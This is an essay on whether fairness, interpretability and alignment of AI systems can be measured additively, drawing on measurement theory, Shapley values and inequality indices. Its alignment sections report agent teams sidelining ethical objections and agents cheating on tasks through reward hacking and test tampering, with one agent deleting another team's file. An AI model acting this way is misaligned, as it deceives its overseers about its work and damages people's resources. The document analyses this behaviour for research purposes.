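A student who applies to several colleges needs only one acceptance. Suppose every college accepts a strong applicant with probability 0.5 and a weak one with probability 0.1, and that this gap of 0.4 is the largest that counts as fair. If both apply to the same two colleges, their chances of at least one acceptance are 0.75 and 0.19, a gap of 0.56. With three colleges the gap is about 0.60. It then shrinks as both chances approach certainty, and falls below 0.4 at nine colleges. An additive unfairness score would instead rise by the same amount with each added college.

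Comparisons between groups have a similar problem. Dwork and Ilvento describe one group in which everyone has a 0.75 chance of acceptance and another in which half have a 0.5 chance and half are certain to get in. With one college, the groups have equal average chances. With two colleges that decide independently, the average chances of getting into at least one are about 0.94 and 0.88. This may not be much of an injustice, since the individuals' chances have moved closer together, but each college would pass an audit that required equal averages, while the two combined would fail it.

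Adding a fair college to a fair system keeps the system fair if everyone already has at least an even chance of being accepted somewhere and the new college accepts each person with probability at least one half. An auditor could use this condition without an additive score.

### A repair that averages

In Dwork and Ilvento's remedy for competing tasks, RandomizeThenClassify, the website picks one task at random, with the same odds for every visitor, and then runs only that task's classifier. If the two tasks are equally likely, Ana and Ben each see the job ad with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The method multiplies every gap by the chance of picking that task, so a gap that was within the limit stays within it. The advertisers don't need to coordinate or retrain anything.

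The drawback of random selection is that people see fewer ads. Under the priority rule, Ana saw an ad with probability 0.90 and Ben with probability 0.98. Random selection lowers these to 0.65 and 0.85, because the website never runs the second classifier when the first rejects someone.

The repair does not make unfairness additive. Suppose two people are alike for both tasks, and the classifiers have unfair gaps of 0.2 and 0.4. With even odds, the gaps in the combined system are 0.1 and 0.2, which total 0.3, the average of the original two. Temperatures average in the same way when equal amounts of a gas are mixed. The operation satisfies monotonicity and keeps fair parts fair, but the combined gap never exceeds the larger original gap, whereas the sum of two positive gaps always would.

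For comparison, Dwork and Ilvento point to differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect what a program publishes. With a limit of ε, changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. Two releases with limits of 0.5 and 1 have a joint limit of 1.5, because the factors multiply and so their exponents add. The sum bounds the worst case, and the actual effect may be smaller, but an engineer can still set a total privacy budget and divide it among releases. Dwork and Ilvento considered a similar budget for fairness, but it would have to use the stricter of the two tasks' distances for each pair of people, which restricts the classifiers more than necessary.

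### Explaining a vote is harder than explaining the voters

In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study ensembles, which are groups of models that reach a decision by voting. They call a type of model interpretable if a computer can generate explanations of its decisions in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For a given kind of explanation, one type is strictly more interpretable than another if the problem of explaining its decisions belongs to a smaller complexity class (a set of problems of bounded difficulty) and the other's is among the hardest in a larger class.

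The researchers compared single models with ensembles on five kinds of explanation. The linear models in the table give each feature a weight and output "yes" if the weighted total passes a threshold.

| Question about a decision | One tree | Many trees | One linear model | Many linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features settle it on their own? | easy | hard | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | easy | hard | easy | hard |
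| What is the smallest set of features that settles it? | hard | harder | easy | harder |
| If these features stay fixed, how often does the decision stay the same? | easy | hard | hard | hard |
| How much credit does each feature get (its Shapley value)? | easy | hard | hard | hard |

"Easy" means solvable in polynomial time. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time method exists if P ≠ NP, the widely held but unproved conjecture that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. "Harder" problems belong to a class that complexity theorists believe, also without proof, is even larger. If P = NP, all the gaps in the first three rows would vanish.

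Two linear models are enough to make the first two questions hard. Bassan and colleagues prove this using the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to an exact target. Suppose, for example, that an applicant can have any of four features, with weights of 3, 5, 8 and 13. One model outputs yes if the total is at least 16, and another outputs yes if it is at most 16. Each is simple to explain on its own. If the ensemble outputs yes only when both models do, the total has to be exactly 16. An applicant with none of the features gets a no. To find out whether any change could reverse that, we have to determine whether some of the weights add up to 16. Here 3 and 13 do, but with hundreds of very long numbers, no known method is always fast.

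Finding the smallest settling set reaches the "harder" level only once five linear models are combined. The last two questions are already hard for a single linear model, at least when its weights can be very large. These are worst-case results, so a particular pair of linear models may still be easy to explain. Using smaller models does not help in general, because an ensemble of many tiny ones is still hard to explain.

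Small ensembles of decision trees are an exception. For any fixed number of trees, a computer can answer every question except the third in polynomial time, but the time grows roughly as m^k for k trees with m end points each. Three trees with 100 end points each give a million combinations, and ten give 10²⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. Neural networks are also an exception, because a computer can quickly rewrite an ensemble of them as one larger network. Voting therefore doesn't move them into a harder complexity class, but a single network is already hard to explain.

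These results do not put interpretability on an additive scale. They order complexity classes, which cannot be added, and they describe whole families of models, so a particular ensemble of three trees has no complexity class of its own. Copies of one model cannot form a standard sequence, because five copies always vote the same way and are no harder to explain than one.

Combining models can reverse their order of interpretability. For the smallest settling set, a single linear model is easier to explain than a single tree, but five linear models are harder to explain than five trees if the standard conjectures hold. This would violate monotonicity, which requires five models of the more interpretable kind to remain more interpretable than five of the other. These comparisons concern the work a computer must do, and people's ability to follow an explanation might not reverse in the same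 way.

### Teams of aligned agents

The evidence on alignment comes from experiments in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which gave 12 tasks to single AI agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. Each task set a business goal against an ethical one. In ten tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal for a client, such as a bank seeking higher profits from lending, in a situation based on a real US enforcement action. The other two were software tasks: recommending news articles when false stories attract more views, and deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

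An AI judge rated the proposals from 1 to 7 on eight criteria adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on average, partly because they more often refused the request, which earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, they still led by 2.27 points. On a request to increase a social media company's growth, for example, single agents averaged 6.53 and teams 3.41.

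To check the AI judge, the researchers had people rate 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human ratings averaged 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI judge. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was only moderate, at 0.57, and the raters were crowdworkers, not ethics specialists. But they also rated single agents higher than teams, by a margin too large to put down to chance.

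The result did not hold for every model. Shen and colleagues tested five models. Claude Sonnet 4 had similarly large gaps. Claude Opus 4.5 had almost no gap on the consultancy and sepsis tasks, but its gap on news recommendation was as large as before. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini had gaps in only some scenarios. The researchers claim only that, in some realistic cases, a single agent's good behaviour does not carry over to a team of such agents, and the Opus 4.1 results are enough to support that claim.

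Alignment scores could hardly add on this rubric, since ten agents with 6 points each cannot make a team with 60. An average would be a fairer test, because agents with equal scores should then form a team with that same score. The Opus 4.1 teams fail that test too. The members' shortfalls from a perfect 7 don't add either. On the social media task, the shortfall grew from 0.47 for single agents to 3.59 for teams, and on a task about selling painkillers, it grew from 1.84 to 3.58. If shortfalls added, both would grow by the same factor for teams of the same size, but the first grew nearly eightfold and the second less than twofold.

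This arithmetic treats the steps of the rubric as equal, which nobody has established, so "2.92 points" may not describe an amount of alignment. Even the direction of the difference could reverse if the scores were renumbered in the same order, unless teams have a larger share of proposals below each possible score. A difference in means does not establish that. The rank correlation with the human raters doesn't depend on equal steps.

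### The same agents in different arrangements

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by four of the same researchers, partly avoids the rubric problem. The researchers asked a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. This percentage has equal steps whatever one thinks of the rubric, but it measures alignment only if catching those cases is the specification's first priority. The instructions called for catching at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of at most 1,000 dollars per patient, which is impossible, so every team had to choose a compromise.

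The researchers tested five Claude models. For Mythos Preview, the most capable, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. So a Mythos Preview team could match a Sonnet 4.6 team only if Mythos Preview led by 58 points when each model worked alone. On a news recommendation task, by contrast, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. An auditor who knew the gap on one task could not have predicted the gap on the other.

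Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents beat teams by 24 points, but the difference fell to 4 points after a regression accounted for these three behaviours. This is only a correlation. The evidence was also weaker for news recommendation, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

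The trials of remedies are better evidence about causes. When the project manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, the teams' score rose by 26 points. When the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone, it rose by 32 points, slightly above the score of single agents. Group chats and mutual review did not work reliably. Shen and colleagues had already seen why review might fail. Agents tended to approve one another's work after running existing tests, and in the consultancy they stopped emailing colleagues who raised ethical objections.

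The teams with and without a safety lead consisted of the same nine agents, so their scores depended on how the agents were arranged as well as on the agents themselves. No function of the agents' separate scores could correctly predict both teams' scores.

Sometimes order alone changes the result. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents (a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate) consider made-up loan applications in turn, in all 24 possible orders. With small models, approval rates ranged from 67 per cent to above 95 per cent, and were lowest when the risk manager went first. The paper reports the spread for large models inconsistently, as 14 points in one place and more than 21 in another, but commutativity clearly fails on either figure.

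### Whether a better way of combining would restore additivity

Resistance is a quantity even though resistances add in series but not in parallel. Someone who believes in a scale of fairness or alignment could likewise respond to the results above by arguing that the researchers combined the systems in the wrong way. This is a good objection, because each failure counts against additivity under only one way of combining systems, and neither the theorems nor the experiments rule out another way under which the attribute does add.

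A better operation would have to satisfy the same axioms as joining rods end to end. People must also be able to carry it out without looking at the scores, and the result must be a system that has the attribute in the same sense as its parts. Some of the axioms are odd for fairness. They require a combined system to be more unfair than either part, and they imply that combining enough copies of a slightly unfair system would produce one at least as unfair as any other. Engineers usually want to combine fair systems and get something equally fair.

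The existing repairs achieve the same thing. RandomizeThenClassify averages, and a safety lead brings a team back to about the level of one agent. Bajaj and colleagues removed the effect of order by having four agents vote separately and a fifth decide. With the smallest model, however, this committee approved about 98 per cent of applicants, including 95 per cent of those with poor credit. Approval rates barely differed between groups because the committee had almost stopped distinguishing good credit risks from bad ones.

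One operation that does pass is combining systems that work on separate cases and never interact. If an auditor counts 3 violations of the specification by one system and 5 by the other, the pair has committed 8. Order doesn't matter, replacing a system with one that commits more violations raises the total, and enough copies of a system that commits violations will exceed any given total. But a company that gives the same system twice as many cases will also roughly double its count, without making the system any less aligned. The count measures the total amount of misconduct, which is useful for estimating harm. It adds because the systems don't influence one another, a condition that a team doesn't meet.

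The same difficulty arises when AI systems are combined with people and institutions. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that even a well-aligned group of AI systems may have harmful effects once it interacts with them. The paper does not test this experimentally, but its argument suggests that anyone proposing an operation for combining systems would have to decide where the combined system ends.

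Anyone who proposes an additive scale would also need to test the operation on systems that interact as the intended users' systems do. An operation that keeps the systems apart would suit a fleet of separate chatbots but give misleading results for a team of agents.

### Which statements the result permits

When an attribute passes the additivity test, as electricity use does, people can say "twice as much" and calculate a total from its parts, provided they combine the parts as they did in the test. For example, a regulator can add up the electricity used by a hundred separate training runs without metering them together.

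When additivity fails, scores for the parts do not justify any statement about the whole. A system can be unfair even if every classifier in it passed a fairness audit, or fair even if one of them failed. Auditors have to test the combined system in the arrangement people will use, and test it again if the order, the priorities or the division of responsibility changes.

Despite this failure, an auditor can still call one team "more" aligned than another if direct comparisons of the whole teams pass the ordering tests. Given the human check, it is reasonable to say that Opus 4.1 teams were less aligned than single agents on the consultancy tasks, but "2.92 points less" requires equal steps on the scale, which nobody has demonstrated. On the sepsis task, "59 percentage points fewer cases" is a sound statement about patients, but it may not also be an amount of alignment.

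When interpretability is measured by computing time, an auditor can say that one type of model is "harder to explain" than another, if the auditor names the kind of explanation and the conjectures involved. Complexity classes give only an order, so "how much harder" has no meaning here. Other attributes that do not add when systems are combined can still support claims about "how much more", as temperature does with its interval scale, but those claims must be justified by something other than addition.

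## Scores that add by construction

Some scores for AI systems add up exactly. Software that explains a loan decision can divide the model's output among the facts about the applicant with nothing left over. One family of unfairness indices splits into unfairness between groups and unfairness within them, and the rates of different kinds of misconduct can sum to an overall rate. These are the best candidates for an additive scale of interpretability, fairness or alignment, so we should check what each sum covers.

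### Dividing a prediction among its features

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a payoff among players who earn it together. Researchers now use his method to explain predictions, treating the model's input features, such as an applicant's income and debt, as the players. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the calculation, which adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the model's output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

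Suppose a model predicts that applicants in general have a 30 per cent chance of repaying a loan. For one applicant, the prediction rises to 50 per cent given only her income, to 40 per cent given only her debt, and to 80 per cent given both.

| Order | Income's contribution | Debt's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Debt first | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 20 | 50 |

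The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the contributions sum to the total change, here 50 points.
- Symmetry: two features that always change the output by the same amount get equal contributions.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Additivity: if the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, v + w, a feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions to v and to w.

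The contributions add even though the features' separate effects do not. Testing the features as people test rods, first each alone and then both together, would show effects of 20 and 10 points alone but 50 together. The Shapley formula gives half of the extra 20 points to each feature. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why anyone should expect importance to be additive when features interact, and asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. The second question can be answered in this example, because income's 30 points are its average effect on the predicted chance of repayment over the two orders in which the features can be added. The first is harder to answer, since another rule could just as well report the extra 20 points separately as a joint effect.

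The additivity axiom comes closer to joining rods, because it can apply to two systems. Suppose the lender adds the output of a second model, which gives this applicant 10 points for her income and ignores debt. Income then contributes 30 + 10 = 40 points to the combined score, and debt contributes 20 + 0 = 20. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out that software can calculate the contributions for a weighted combination of models from the contributions for each model. The contributions do add across systems, but they do so because the lender adds the outputs. This additivity does not make the combination as easy to explain as its members, and Bassan and colleagues found that combining models by voting can make explanations much harder to compute.

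Interpretability is a property of a whole model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it as how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure, whereas attribution only divides up a single prediction. Contributions of 30 and 20 points could come from a two-line rule or a huge neural network. If a prediction equals the baseline, its contributions sum to zero however easy or hard the model is to understand.

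Even as measures of importance, the contributions depend on how the features are listed. Suppose the data contain the applicant's debt in both pounds and dollars. If the method estimates missing features from the ones it has, either column is as informative as both. Applying Kumar and colleagues' derivation to the loan example then gives each debt column 8.3 points, or 16.7 together instead of 20, and raises income from 30 to 33.3. The total is still 50. By contrast, cutting a rod in two changes neither the combined length of the pieces nor the length of the rod next to it.

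Overlapping features also make the ranking unstable. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), retraining a model 20 times and changing only the random seed can put income first in about half the runs and the debt-to-income ratio first in the other half.

Efficiency can also mislead people who want to know what would change a decision. Suppose a model's score depends only on years in a job, rising from 0 at the start to 60 after five years and then falling by 10 points a year. When an applicant with six years is compared with a new starter, her years in the job must get a contribution of +50, because nothing else affects the score. But one more year would lower her score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for flexible models such as neural networks, methods with this axiom and a form of linearity can do no better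 than random guessing on such questions. This is a worst-case result, but they also found failures on standard datasets. They suggest changing the feature and running the model again instead.

### Splitting unfairness between and within groups

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, wanted to say which of two unfair algorithms is more unfair. They give each person a number for how much the decision benefits them, then measure how unequal these benefits are with generalised entropy, a family of indices that economists use for incomes. For n people with benefits b₁ to bₙ and a mean of μ, the index of order α is

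E = 1/(nα(α−1)) · Σ[(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1],

where α is any number except 0 and 1. In one of their rules, a person the algorithm wrongly refuses gets a benefit of 0, a person who gets the correct decision gets 1, and a person it wrongly accepts gets 2.

Take four loan applicants in two groups. Both people in group 1 get correct decisions, so their benefits are 1 and 1. In group 2, one decision is correct and the other is an undeserved loan, so the benefits are 1 and 2. The mean is 1.25, and the index of order 2 is

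[3 × (0.64 − 1) + (2.56 − 1)] / 8 = 0.06.

The between-group part is the index calculated after replacing each person's benefit with their group's mean. The benefits become 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.5, which gives 0.02. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the groups' own indices, which are zero for group 1 and about 0.056 for group 2. Group 2's weight is its share of the population times the square of the ratio of its mean to the overall mean, or 0.5 × 1.44 = 0.72, so the within-group part is 0.04. The two parts add up to the overall index, 0.06, as they would for any benefits and any grouping.

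This sum covers two sources of inequality among the people one algorithm affects. Joining populations does not add their indices. Two people with benefits of 1 and 1 have an index of zero, and so do two people with 2 and 2, but all four together have an index of 0.056. Monotonicity fails as well:

| Benefits | Index alone | Index after two people with benefits of 2 join |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.056 |
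| 1, 2 | 0.056 | 0.031 |

Speicher and colleagues defend the index by the axioms it satisfies. It does not depend on who receives which benefit, and it stays the same if the whole population is copied. It falls when benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their positions, and it is zero when everyone benefits equally. The Gini index, a common measure of income inequality, does not split exactly into between-group and within-group parts. Speicher and colleagues cite Anthony Shorrocks's 1980 result that, among smooth indices that do split this way, generalised entropy is the only family unaffected by both population size and the unit of benefit.

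Some of these requirements settle moral questions, even though each can seem reasonable. Requiring a score to ignore the unit means that only relative differences count. Suppose one lender offers two equally deserving people 1,000 and 2,000 pounds, and another offers 4,000 and 6,000. The first lender is more unfair by the index of order 2 (0.056 against 0.02), but the second is more unfair by the gap in pounds (2,000 against 1,000). Tsang and Shehadeh (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures*, note that there is no consensus on whether to measure fairness in absolute or relative terms, and that the choice is often subjective. Some of the conditions they discuss keep optimisation problems solvable, which is a good reason to adopt a formula but is not evidence about fairness.

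The order α can change which of two algorithms scores as more unfair. Suppose one wrongly refuses one person in ten, the other wrongly accepts one in ten, and both get everyone else right. At α = 2, the algorithm that wrongly refuses has the higher unfairness score, 0.056 against 0.037, but at α = 3 the one that wrongly accepts does, 0.046 against 0.039. The axioms allow both values, so choosing between them is a judgement about which mistake is worse.

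The index also gives more weight to larger groups. In an example from Speicher and colleagues, group A contains 70 per cent of the relevant people and group B 30 per cent. One classifier has false positive rates of 80 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B, and another has these rates reversed. The inequality between groups is 0.06 when the larger group does worse and 0.04 when the smaller one does, although the gap is 20 points both times. Someone mainly concerned with the treatment of minorities might want the index to be higher when the smaller group does worse.

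Finally, the benefits need a true zero. Speicher and colleagues accept that the values assigned to benefits should depend on the context. If an auditor used 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the differences between benefits would stay the same, but the index for the four loan applicants would drop from 0.06 to about 0.019.

### Counting misconduct

If alignment means following a specification, an obvious measure is how often a system breaks the specification. Probabilities add over disjoint events, meaning events that cannot both happen in the same run. If an agent tampers with its tests in 3 per cent of runs and deletes files it should have kept in a different 2 per cent, it does one or the other in 5 per cent.

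Adding counts gives the wrong total when the categories overlap. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents. Its counts by severity, including the unrated reports, sum to 3,607. Its counts for the thirteen listed types of misbehaviour sum to 4,902, because one report can belong to several types.

One example of a misconduct rate comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, a behaviour known as reward hacking. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8 per cent, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than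 Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The share of runs in which a system cheats has a true zero, so we can say that Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra in these tests. With so few runs, the long-run ratio could be quite different. Rates add across kinds of event in one system's runs, but not across systems. If two agents with rates of 2 and 10 per cent split the work equally and neither affects the other, their joint rate is 6 per cent rather than 12.

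A rate also depends on the mix of situations. Suppose two systems do coding and bookkeeping:

| | Coding | Bookkeeping | Equal mix | 90% coding, 10% bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2% | 10% | 6% | 2.8% |
| System B | 5% | 4% | 4.5% | 4.9% |

B cheats less often in the equal mix, but A cheats less often once coding makes up more than two-thirds of the work. Gray Swan's average gives all 25 scenarios the same weight. Few customers' work will match that weighting, so buyers should look at the results for each scenario.

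The averages alone can sometimes show that one model cheated more than another in most scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates in the 25 scenarios average 0.8 per cent, so none of them can be much above 20 per cent. To average 62.8 per cent, Gemini 3.8 Flash must have exceeded that ceiling in at least 14 scenarios, so it cheated more than GPT-6.2 Astra in most of them. The averages for Opus 5.5 (4.1 per cent) and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0 per cent) are too close for a similar argument.

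The situation also includes other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that in networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. If those rates held everywhere, the overall cheating rate would be about 6 per cent when a tenth of agents had a cheating neighbour and 23 per cent when half did.

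*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that, when people or programs try to make a system misbehave, comparing rates from different tests can be like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. For example, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a set of cyber tests cheated, but those results cannot be ranked with Gray Swan's because the tasks were different.

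Rates also count a trivial breach and a disastrous one equally. One agent in Gray Swan's tests deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and that counts as one run with cheating, the same as a run in which an agent took a harmless shortcut. Weighting the runs by harm would fix this, but it requires deciding how much of one harm equals another, just as averaging across criteria requires weighing the criteria against each other.

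### Imposed axioms and discovered ones

Experiments could have shown that length and mass are not additive, and strictly speaking, mass is not. Representing the joining of rods by addition is a convention, but it works only because rods satisfy the axioms. By contrast, no experiment could show that correctly calculated Shapley contributions fail to sum to the total. Sarpong and Commey describe a claim of this kind as "a theorem about the method, not a hypothesis about a particular dataset".

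A reader can check whether a score adds by construction by imagining the same calculation on meaningless inputs. If a programmer trained the loan model on shuffled records, its contributions would still add up. If the four applicants' benefits were random positive numbers, the index would still split exactly into two parts. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately absurd definition of undesirable behaviour, which counts any response that contains the word "hibiscus". The share of such responses has a true zero and adds over disjoint events, but it has nothing to do with safety.

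An imposed axiom can still suggest an experiment. Researchers could show people pairs of outcomes and ask whether a decision becomes fairer when benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one. If people consistently said it did not, the index would not represent their judgements of fairness. If they said it did, that would support the index's ordering, but not the claim that fairness adds across systems.

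The best defence of these scores is that an index can be useful even if it was constructed rather than discovered. A consumer price index depends on a basket of goods that statisticians choose, and governments still use it to adjust pensions. Speicher and colleagues applied the unfairness index to classifiers they trained on the COMPAS data, with increasingly strict limits on the difference in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. As the gap between the groups shrank, inequality among white defendants rose, and at some settings total inequality rose too. An audit of the gap alone would have missed this. The finding depends on the benefit values they used, but it does not require unfairness to be a quantity like length.

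This defence works only if the publisher states the choices and makes them before seeing the results. A developer who could pick the order afterwards could make either the wrongful refusal or the wrongful acceptance look less unfair.

### Which statements the result permits

Shapley values can show how much more one feature contributed to a single prediction than another, both as a difference and as a ratio. In the loan example, income contributed 10 points more than debt, or one and a half times as much, given that baseline and that list of features. Shapley values do not justify even ranking models by interpretability.

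An auditor can use an unfairness index to say that one algorithm is more unfair than another by that index, and that a third of the four applicants' inequality, measured by the index, lies between the groups. Whether one algorithm is "twice as unfair" as another depends on the formula. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) ranks populations in the same order as the index of order 2, but when the index doubles, the coefficient rises by only 41 per cent. The index is preferable if the between-group and within-group parts must add up to the total, but whether to require that is a choice.

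Misconduct rates can support the claim that one model cheated twice as often as another on the tested mix of scenarios. To call the model that cheated less "more aligned", we also need the order to hold for the mixes users care about, and cheating to be what the specification mainly rules out. Even then, we can't call it "ten times as aligned", because the ratio depends on whether we count the runs with cheating or the runs without. Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but their shares of runs without cheating, 92.0 and 99.2 per cent, differ by a factor of only 1.08.

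## Testing for quantity when nothing can be combined

Psychologists faced the problem of attributes that don't add long before AI researchers did. From 1932 to 1940 the British Association's committee on sensation, usually called the Ferguson committee after its chairman, argued over whether anyone could measure loudness. Luce and Suppes reduce the case that Campbell and other physicists made against it to three propositions:

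- Measurement requires a form of quantification that experiments can confirm or reject.
- The only known form comes from concatenating objects in a way that satisfies the axioms for length and mass.
- Psychology has no such operation of its own.

The psychologists accepted that they had no such operation. Playing two sounds together only recovers a scale of physical intensity, which does not match how loud the sounds seem. Stevens responded by loosening the definition of measurement. In 1964 Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey kept the physicists' demand for experimental tests, but showed that it can be met without concatenation. The economist Gérard Debreu had independently published a similar theory in 1960.

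### How two factors can measure each other

Luce and Tukey's theory of conjoint measurement requires an outcome that depends on two factors, and it uses only the order of the outcomes. For example, the mass of a solid block depends on its volume and its material. Suppose a 2-litre block of material P balances a 1-litre block of Q, and a 2-litre block of Q balances a 1-litre block of R. Changing P to Q makes up for halving the volume, and so does changing Q to R, so the two changes are equal steps. P, Q and R therefore form a standard sequence, although nobody has combined two materials. Each step is the same increase in the logarithm of density.

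An auditor could try the same with AI systems and test scenarios. The outcome, written (a, x), is how often system a follows its specification in scenario x. The axioms are as follows.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | ≿ is transitive and complete | Any two results are comparable, and comparisons never run in a circle |
| Independence | (a,x) ≿ (b,x) exactly when (a,y) ≿ (b,y), and likewise for scenarios | Systems keep their order in every scenario, and scenarios keep theirs for every system |
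| Double cancellation | if (a,y) ≿ (b,x) and (b,z) ≿ (c,y), then (a,z) ≿ (c,x) | Trade-offs between the factors are consistent |
| Solvability | for any a, x and y there is a b with (b,x) ~ (a,y), and likewise for scenarios | Some system exactly makes up for any change of scenario |
| Archimedean | no endless standard sequence fits between two fixed levels | Enough equal steps will pass any level |

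If the axioms hold, there are numbers f for the systems and g for the scenarios such that

(a,x) ≿ (b,y) exactly when f(a) + g(x) ≥ f(b) + g(y).

Here f measures how reliably a system follows the specification, and g measures how easy a scenario makes it to do so. The only changes that preserve this representation are adding a constant to every f, adding another to every g, and multiplying both by the same positive number. So both factors have interval scales with a common unit.

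Double cancellation follows from addition. If f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x) and f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y), adding the two inequalities and cancelling f(b) and g(y) gives f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x). Double cancellation needs its own test because data can be ordered without satisfying it. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that it does not follow from weak order, the Archimedean axiom, a form of solvability and a further condition on trade-offs.

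### An orderly table that fails

Suppose three systems follow the specification at these rates:

| System | Scenario x | Scenario y | Scenario z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10% | 30% | 35% |
| b | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| c | 40% | 65% | 80% |

The rates rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds. Since 30 is above 25, moving from scenario x to y helps more than replacing system a with b. Since 70 is above 65, moving from y to z helps more than replacing b with c. Moving from x to z should therefore help more than replacing a with c. But a reaches only 35 per cent in z, while c reaches 40 per cent in x. Rescaling the percentages can't fix this, because the argument depends only on which of two rates is higher.

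If system a's rate in scenario z were 45 per cent, additive numbers would exist. One set gives the systems 0, 4 and 6 and the scenarios 0, 5 and 8. Another gives the systems 0, 10 and 12 and the scenarios 0, 11 and 14. In both sets, the nine sums come in the same order as the nine rates. Nine results are too few to fix the scale, but in every set that works, the step from a to b is larger than the step from b to c. We can see this by comparing both with the step from scenario y to z. That step is smaller than the step from a to b, because a's rate in z (45) is below b's rate in y (50). It is larger than the step from b to c, because b's rate in z (70) is above c's rate in y (65). So the order of the results in a table of this kind can be enough to support a claim about "how much more".

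### The Rasch model

Observed success rates contain random error, so psychologists who want an interval scale usually fit a statistical model instead of checking the axioms. Item response theory is a family of models that infer people's abilities and the difficulties of test items from right and wrong answers. Ability here is a latent variable, which means an unobserved attribute inferred from a pattern of observed responses. The simplest of these models, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each person one ability θ and each item one difficulty b. If p is the probability of a correct answer, then

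ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b.

The left side is the log-odds of success. Someone whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so one unit raises the chance of success to 73 per cent and two units raise it to 88 per cent.

In the Rasch model, log-odds are the sum of a number for the person and a number for the item. Log-odds also preserve the order of the probabilities, so if the model is exactly right, the true probabilities must satisfy independence and double cancellation. But the model can fit approximately even when they don't. A Rasch model fitted to the log-odds in the failing table above comes within 5 percentage points of all nine rates. With 100 runs per cell, chance alone would often produce errors of that size, so a test of fit would be unlikely to detect the problem.

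### Whether a good fit shows a quantity

*The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) presented Rasch's model as a practical form of conjoint measurement, with the statistical tests that the algebraic theory lacked. In 2004 Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh defended a similar position against Joel Michell, who holds that psychologists assume their attributes are quantities without checking. They argued that researchers who fit a model like Rasch's do test this assumption, though only together with the model's other assumptions.

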